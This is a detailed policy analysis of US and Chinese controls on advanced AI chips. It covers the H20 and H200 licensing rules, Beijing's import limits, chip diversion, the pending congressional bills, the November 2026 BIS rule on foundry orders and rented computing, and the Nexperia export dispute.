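A company could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by dividing one powerful processor into several weaker ones for the buyer to link. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The H20 uses a cut-down version of the H100's die. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives densities of 19.4 for the H100 and 2.9 for the H20, which imply that both dies measure about 816 mm².

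A chip for data centres needs a licence for China if it falls into any row of this table.

| Control level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H20 fits none of the rows because its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and its density is just under 3.2. In November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of the chip.

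### Why the H20 runs models well

TPP does not measure memory, and the H20's memory is better than the H100's. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. To generate each token (a word or part of one), the processor has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.9. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes the H20 half a millisecond. The H20's calculating circuits are idle most of the time until data arrives, so having fewer of them makes little difference to its speed.

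Each extra user served with the same memory read adds half a millisecond of arithmetic on the H20. Beyond about 44 users, the H100 would be faster. This example leaves out the memory that each user's conversation needs, but it agrees with the figures in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*. When serving few users at a time, the H20 has 25% less delay between tokens than the H100, and its peak output is 20% higher. Training requires far more arithmetic per memory read, and the H20 can be 6.7 times slower than the H100 for that work.

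The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed adding a limit on memory bandwidth to the export rules. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that developers now run models extensively while creating new ones, for instance to generate training data, so a chip that runs models well also speeds up development.

### From the H20 to the H200

By early 2025, according to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, enough to more than double the number in China. A separate US rule forbids exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. IFP calculated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centres. In April 2025 the US government blocked the exports, citing the supercomputer rule.

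In summer 2025 the Trump administration reversed its decision to block H20 sales to China, in return for 15% of the revenue. *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025) discusses this change. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more advanced H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. He continued to refuse sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to which the H200 belongs.

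Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the agency now considers license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of those to US customers, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

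An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. The easier review applies only to chips exported from there, while chips sent directly from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first bring the chips into the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

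The limit on sales volume was generous. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow it to sell about 1 million to China.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

Before Trump approved the H200, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another reduced-performance Nvidia chip. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that within weeks of Trump's announcement, the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 too. By May, Nvidia had orders but had not delivered any chips. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

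Beijing relaxed its position slightly in the summer. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted the companies to run models on Chinese processors. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each had US permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

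By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Chinese import approval, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why, but Chinese import limits and growing hostility in Congress are both plausible reasons. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately.

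The estimated stock of 600,000 processors in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with those reported sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter. An eight-processor H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 per processor. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 processors, and 600,000 would cost $22.5 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other periods or under other countries. The stock estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, may also be too high.

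The table converts these quantities into H100s, first by processing speed and then by memory bandwidth. Huawei's row uses Epoch AI's output estimates.

| Processors | Number | H100s by processing speed | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s ordered by early 2025 | 1.3 million | 190,000 | 1.6 million |
| H200s that $2.4 billion would buy | 64,000 | 64,000 | 92,000 |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 | 860,000 |
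| H200s allowed under the US volume limit | 1 million | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.2 million |

If Beijing had let in all the Nvidia chips that the US allowed, they would have added more processing power than China could expect from Huawei in 2026. The chips that seem to have been delivered added less than a tenth of the processing power expected from Huawei.

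### Do sales weaken Huawei or strengthen China?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips will keep building on its software, CUDA, and that Chinese chip designers will lose customers. In BIS's announcement of the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that excluding the company gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its products. BIS (2023) had acknowledged that the controls might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill gaps in the market.

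Opponents argue that the sales give China compute it could not otherwise get. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reasons that Huawei's factories cannot meet Chinese demand, so imported H200s would add to China's compute without replacing Huawei's Ascend chips. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, that ratio would fall to between 6.7 and slightly above 1. IFP also warned that producing H200s could use up memory and packaging capacity needed for American customers' Blackwell chips.

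Huawei's order book seems to support Huang. The company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and its customers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Huawei could not fill the orders it had, so more H200s would have reduced its backlog before they reduced its sales. The same three customers evidently wanted Nvidia's chips too, since they ordered over 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion.

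Huang's argument is stronger on software. When DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, it gave early access to Huawei but not Nvidia. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses offered V4 within hours of its release. Adapting models to Ascend makes it easier to choose Huawei next time, and Chinese developers had less reason to do this work when they could easily buy Nvidia's chips.

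But US sales could only hold Huawei back if Beijing allowed them, and its plans leave little room for foreign chips. Officials are pushing for Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of domestic demand. A draft plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centres has the same target, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. TrendForce forecasts that foreign companies' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Chinese chip suppliers would have 56%, and processors designed in-house by Chinese internet companies would have 23%. By August TrendForce expected the total Chinese share to reach 90%.

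IFP had predicted that Beijing would reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington did. But it wrongly expected that, because no Chinese chip could match the H200, Chinese companies would be free to buy it in large numbers.

Companies could still be short of processors even if Chinese suppliers gain a larger share of the market. According to figures published by the Chinese outlet Guancha, the market was about 4 million AI processors in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, and Chinese companies supplied roughly 1.6 million, including 812,000 from Huawei. TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If all Chinese shipments grew at that rate, they would reach about 3 million. If those shipments made up 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million, smaller than in 2025. This estimate is rough because Guancha's count gives foreign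 companies a much larger share of the 2025 market than TrendForce's server figures do, and because the calculation counts strong and weak processors equally.

Like DeepSeek's founder, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has complained about the supply of chips. He said a US rule issued in November to restrict access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to influence policy, so prices are better evidence. By the end of October, an eight-processor H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per processor, including its share of the server, while Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT card.

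In the short run, the evidence from 2026 favours the opponents. Chinese companies would have used far more H200s than they received, and Huawei would still have sold everything it could make. In the long run, Huang may be right that Nvidia's absence speeds up the development of Chinese software. But resuming US sales would do little to prevent that while Beijing rations the imports.

### How domestic supply affects Beijing's decisions

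ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China between those who want to speed up AI development with H200s and those who put self-reliance first. Beijing's decisions have depended partly on what Chinese companies can make. When regulators banned the H20 in 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C already had about five times the H20's total processing performance, although its memory was slower. The H200 was harder to replace, and officials allowed some imports for training, where Chinese processors are weakest. They wanted companies to use Chinese chips for running models, which the more plentiful Ascend 950PR does reasonably well.

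If this pattern continues, Beijing will become less willing to allow H200 imports as Huawei delivers more of its 950DT, which is suited to training. Beijing might allow more if Huawei runs out of stockpiled foreign memory before CXMT can supply a replacement.

A shortage has not been enough to change Beijing's policy, since Chinese officials withheld approval for most of the H200s while prices tripled. Relying on Nvidia is risky for China because Washington can withdraw permission, as it did with the H20. Refusing the chips also does less harm while Chinese companies can rent similar ones abroad. Stricter US rules on renting could therefore make Beijing more willing to accept licensed imports, if Nvidia still offers them.

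### What is known about diversion

Some restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, but there is no reliable public count. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* reports that US prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision. On 1 December 2026 Huang testified to Congress under oath behind closed doors. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had accepted that some chips were diverted to China. Huang maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. That may not settle the matter, because US export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

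Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces unproven allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Huang lost his post for 11 days in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him.

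Researchers have also found numerical patterns in Chinese companies' published models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Even if they were, the companies could have rented Blackwells in other countries rather than using smuggled ones.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote the AI Overwatch Act and had it included in the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a say over licences for advanced chips, similar to its role in arms sales,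 and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres.

Trump already refuses to allow Blackwell sales, so at first the ban would mainly prevent him from reversing that policy. Eastland describes the H200 as one generation below the chips the ban covers, so H200 sales could continue, though Congress might be able to block individual licences.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

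IFP recommends locating a chip by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a request, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is less informative, since network congestion can also cause delays. Measurements from several servers can show which country a chip is in, and IFP says the method needs no new hardware.

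An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

As of 5 December neither bill had become law. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia and the White House kept out of the 2025 defence bill, would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. The January rule on the H200 later included a similar condition. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so Republican leaders have a reason to settle the terms before then. Tracking would make it harder to smuggle new chips into China, but the processors already there would keep working.

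## The November 2026 rule on foundry orders and rented computing

Chinese companies that cannot get enough processors from Nvidia or Huawei have had two other sources abroad. They could design a chip and have a foreign foundry make it, or rent processors in a data centre outside China. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts both.

### How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its main die. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC alerted the US government and cut off Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The think tank CSIS later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC dies, enough for about a million Ascend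 910Cs.

A foundry knows which process it uses, but it may not know how fast the finished chip will be. BIS (2025) found that contracts could forbid foundries from examining confidential design files, and that a chip's speed is hard to judge even with access to them. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. BIS had seen Chinese buyers use intermediaries and shell companies to get around its controls.

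BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. That threshold was too high. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, one of Huawei's 665 mm² dies would have about 44 billion, too few to trigger the warning.

### The January 2025 presumption

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies now had to presume that a logic chip was a controlled AI processor if it was made at 16/14 nm or below, or if its transistors were not flat, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains. They needed a licence to ship it unless they could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

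- Trusted designer: BIS had approved the chip's designer by name, or the designer counted as "authorised" because it was based in Taiwan or an allied country and agreed to supply information that the foundry would pass on to BIS.
- Foundry check: the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that the finished product had few enough transistors.
- Packager check: an approved packaging and testing company confirmed the transistor count.

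The basic limit for both checks was 30 billion transistors, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, 2026). BIS preferred transistor count to the designer's own description because the foundry and packager can together verify it.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging and testing companies. Companies headquartered in China cannot join either list, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. They and small unapproved designers elsewhere could still use the foundry and packager checks.

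### What changed for foundry orders

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives many designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to the law firm K&L Gates in National Law Review (2026), designers can no longer use the foundry and packager checks if they or their ultimate parent companies are based in China or another country in certain US control groups. The same applies to designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Their chips now generally need a licence unless BIS has approved the designer.

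BIS says it needs oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. According to ETNews, BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from using front companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips, each kept below the transistor limit, from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. Because the rule depends on the ultimate parent as well as the designer's location, a company cannot avoid it by moving its design office abroad.

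TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customer has a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. It will generally limit the affected Chinese designers to 28 and 40 nm, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. TSMC will also look more closely at customers' major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe, Japan or the United States.

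### Three orders at TSMC

Suppose a designer in Beijing orders a 7 nm AI processor with 28 billion transistors. Before 19 November, TSMC could have packaged the chip, confirmed the transistor count and overcome the presumption. But a low transistor count does not guarantee that a chip is slow enough to export. If this one matched the A100's transistor density and performance per unit of area, it would measure about 427 mm² and have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,580. Its performance density would be 6.0, just above the limit of 5.92 for such a chip. The designer would have needed a licence, but TSMC could have discovered this only by checking the chip's performance.

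Now neither check is available, so the order needs a licence. BIS still presumes denial for AI processors sent directly to China from other countries, so the designer is unlikely to get a licence. A processor that really did fall below the performance limits would also be held up.

The second customer is a Chinese company that wants a 16 nm chip with 5 billion transistors for phones or cars. The chip has a sixth of the transistors allowed under the old checks and is no use for training AI models. TSMC could previously have shipped it after a routine check, but the presumption now applies to it as it does to the AI processor. The customer has to wait for a licence that BIS will probably grant.

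A Chinese order for a 28 nm controller, such as the chip that lets operators restart a server remotely, can go ahead. The presumption does not apply because the process is above 16/14 nm and uses flat transistors. TSMC will still ask who owns the customer and where the chip is going.

### Paused shipments and designers outside China

Within days of the rule's release, TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they were suspending some deliveries while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Samsung's customers include ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun. An industry insider expected US officials to approve phone chips, but only after delays that could seriously disrupt manufacturing.

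*美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that the suspension covered only some of the chips for ByteDance and Kunlun, and that nobody had confirmed how many shipments stopped.

TSMC also paused some shipments to designers outside China while it reviewed whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A source quoted there expected the delays to hurt many Asian start-ups. A Singaporean company designing a 12 nm car chip has lost the same two checks as a Chinese one, although it can apply for approval.

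Israeli designers of advanced AI chips also face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). They cannot become "authorised" because Israel is not one of the qualifying countries. South Korean packaging companies could lose work, since six of the 24 companies on the original packager list are Korean.

In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the authorised status of designers in allied countries and Taiwan to 31 December 2026. Those that apply for full approval by then can keep the status for 180 days after applying, so a company that applies on the last day has until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not decided by then, the company could still use the foundry or packager check for an ordinary chip, but not for a powerful AI processor.

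The rule harms phone and car chips because it uses the process node as a warning sign. A node is easy to verify, but 16/14 nm has been in use for about a decade, and most chips made at or below it are not AI processors. BIS could reduce the harm by quickly licensing chips with few transistors and no HBM, or by restoring the foundry check for them. A limit of 30 billion transistors would be too high, as the Beijing example shows. A limit of 10 billion would let through many phone and car chips while excluding large AI dies, although BIS would still have to stop customers from combining several small dies in one package.

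### Renting processors in other countries

As the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Another National Law Review (2026) article attributes much of this growth to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, although smuggling probably accounted for some of it. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best processors but apparently could legally rent them.

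BIS had long treated renting computing power as a service, not an export. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In both cases, the customer used the computer remotely and received no hardware or controlled software.

The Biden administration tried to limit the practice in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. The rule divided countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Close allies would have been largely exempt, licence applications for most other countries would have had a presumption of approval within limits, and those for China and other arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. The law firm Perkins Coie puts the basic quota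 for a middle-tier country at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end processors. A country could have doubled its quota by making an agreement with the US government.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply fully, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals it, including its country tiers and its controls on model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). BIS now looks at who is using the computing power instead of setting national quotas.

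### The 12 million TPP threshold

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS applies the same test to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. It will consider applications case by case.

The threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the processors these customers can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s. The number is lower for newer chips.

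| Nvidia processor | TPP each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold of 758 processors is a small cluster for a leading AI company. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 H800s. The United States had allowed Tencent to buy 100,000 H200s, which is 132 times the threshold.

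Several Chinese customers can exceed the limit together. If two companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre, their combined access is about 12.7 million TPP. Spreading processors across several buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites are linked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital.

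The threshold should therefore restrict training more than everyday use of finished models. Training one large model requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly, so splitting the work between sites would link them. A company running a finished model could put separate copies in several unconnected data centres, each with fewer than 758 H100s. The definition seems to allow this, although BIS can notify individual suppliers that they need a licence for a particular customer or site.

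Suppliers must also find out how the data centre checks its clients and whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use. The rule also covers indirect access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence may be needed when a company from another country uses the processors to train or supply models for a Chinese one.

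BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. An online shop or video app can keep renting processors to choose what each user sees, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new text or video. This distinction will be hard to enforce because a customer could switch the same processors from one use to the other by changing only the software.

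Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The Chinese companies that depend on them could therefore still be using the processors in early December.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip installed there has never been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent it without triggering the new control. This gap may matter little if American cloud companies turn such customers away to avoid political trouble.

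### Licences for five more countries

BIS also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high there. It can add other countries to the list. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

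Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the five countries if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the chips, their quantity and their destination. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. But it is not exempt from the 12 million TPP rule, so it still needs a licence if it plans to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

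BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. That gives the five countries a reason to police their data centres. It could also give them a reason to buy Huawei's processors, though Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

The government argues for restricting rentals because a Chinese company can train the same model on rented processors as on its own. BIS argues that such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and other military or intelligence work. Its press release, BIS (2026), says the rule brings remote access further into line with existing controls on shipping the chips. Renting leaves the United States more control than selling, because the processors stay outside China and the operator can cut off a customer, but the customer may already have finished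 training its model and downloaded it by then.

The main legal objection is that Congress has authorised BIS to control only exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access, which suggests that the agency once thought it needed that authority. Congress has not passed the bill.

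BIS answers that it is regulating the hardware. In its view, a data centre that starts using its chips for a prohibited customer has made a new transfer of those chips, even if they have not moved. This argument is strongest for new shipments, since BIS already restricts exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is weaker for a data centre that received its chips legally and continues serving the same customers. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition a licence for those existing services would lift.

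BIS also says some rentals were illegal before November. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this control "has never been limited" to chips delivered to Chinese companies. In BIS's view, it also applied when a Chinese company was the sole or main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

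The old and new tests can give different results. If a Chinese company rents 400 of a data centre's 600 H100s, it uses 6.3 million TPP, about half the new threshold. But it has two-thirds of the centre's computing power, so BIS would say the chips already needed a licence. If Chinese customers rent 1,000 H100s in a centre with 10,000, they have only a tenth of the capacity but exceed the new threshold.

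Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as an attempt to make the ban retroactive. The companies have a good argument, since BIS's published advice was that renting was not an export and the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement covered Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were located. That guidance supports a licence requirement for chips sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but it does not settle whether renting processors to that subsidiary counts as an export.

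According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the agencies disagreed. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could revise the rule afterwards. A new law on remote access would give the restrictions a firmer legal basis.

### Will designers turn to SMIC?

Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, according to a source quoted by The Straits Times. If they cannot get licences, the obvious alternative is SMIC's 7 nm process. Critics of export controls might expect the extra orders to strengthen SMIC and increase China's output of AI processors.

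In the short run, the orders would mostly change whose chips SMIC makes. Many designers were already waiting for its 7 nm lines, so a new customer can get wafers only if another customer gives them up. For China, the processors no longer made for it by TSMC and Samsung would be a net loss.

Replacing them would also take more wafers. Suppose Chinese designers lose 2,000 TSMC wafers a month, each holding about 126 dies of 450 mm². At an 80% yield, those wafers would provide about 200,000 working dies. At the 40% yield that industry insiders attribute to Chinese fabs, SMIC would need 4,000 wafers a month to produce as many, or 13% of China's estimated advanced capacity in 2025. SMIC would have to take that capacity from Huawei or phone chips.

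Phone companies could put more pressure on SMIC's capacity by moving some designs there if their US licences take too long. AI designers using SMIC would face shortages of both logic dies and HBM. Redesigning and testing a chip for a different foundry would also take many months, even if SMIC had room.

The rule probably adds little to the capacity SMIC would have built without it, because SMIC's growth depends more on tools, yields and memory supply than on finding customers. Demand was already strong enough to justify expansion, and the government was financing it. Over several years, new customers could still help SMIC pay for more lines and gain experience with larger dies.

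The restrictions on renting could have a larger and faster effect because they can cut Chinese companies off from processors that are already running, including Blackwells that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. Other customers could then rent those processors, which would increase the supply of computing power outside China's AI industry. The size of this shift will depend mainly on the licences BIS grants before the February deadline.

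## The Nexperia dispute and China's own export controls

China has responded to several US chip restrictions with its own export controls on minerals. In October 2025 it also blocked exports of finished parts from the chipmaker Nexperia. Most were diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each, but carmakers in Europe and North America had to halt or cut production without them.

### From the affiliates rule to the export ban

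Nexperia is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and grew out of the chip division of Philips. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but at the time a listing did not cover a company's subsidiaries. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) reported the warning, citing court documents.

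On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds stakes together, so two listed companies holding 30% and 20% meet the threshold. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a listed company could run a factory through a 49% stake without the restrictions applying. Wingtech, which was on the Entity List, owned all of Nexperia, so the restrictions were due to apply to Nexperia after a 60-day grace period.

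The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. His order let him block or reverse company decisions for up to a year. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), on 4 October China's Commerce Ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts, and on 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, a company court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

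The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the order to serious governance failings and denies that it was aimed at any country. The timing suggests that US policy also mattered, since the order came one day after it became clear that US restrictions would reach the company (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*). Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) reports that Zhang's plan to ship machines out of Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China also triggered the order. These accounts are compatible. The court later found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy in response to approaching sanctions without consulting colleagues, so US pressure probably helped cause the conduct that the Dutch government objected to.

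### Why cheap parts stopped car factories

Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but sent most of them to Dongguan in southern China, where its largest plant cuts them into dies, packages the dies and tests the finished parts. According to Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, about 80% of the company's capacity for finished products was in mainland China, and Dongguan alone had 70%. Beijing could therefore block parts made from European wafers. CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, blamed years of decisions that had left Europe without enough packaging capacity.

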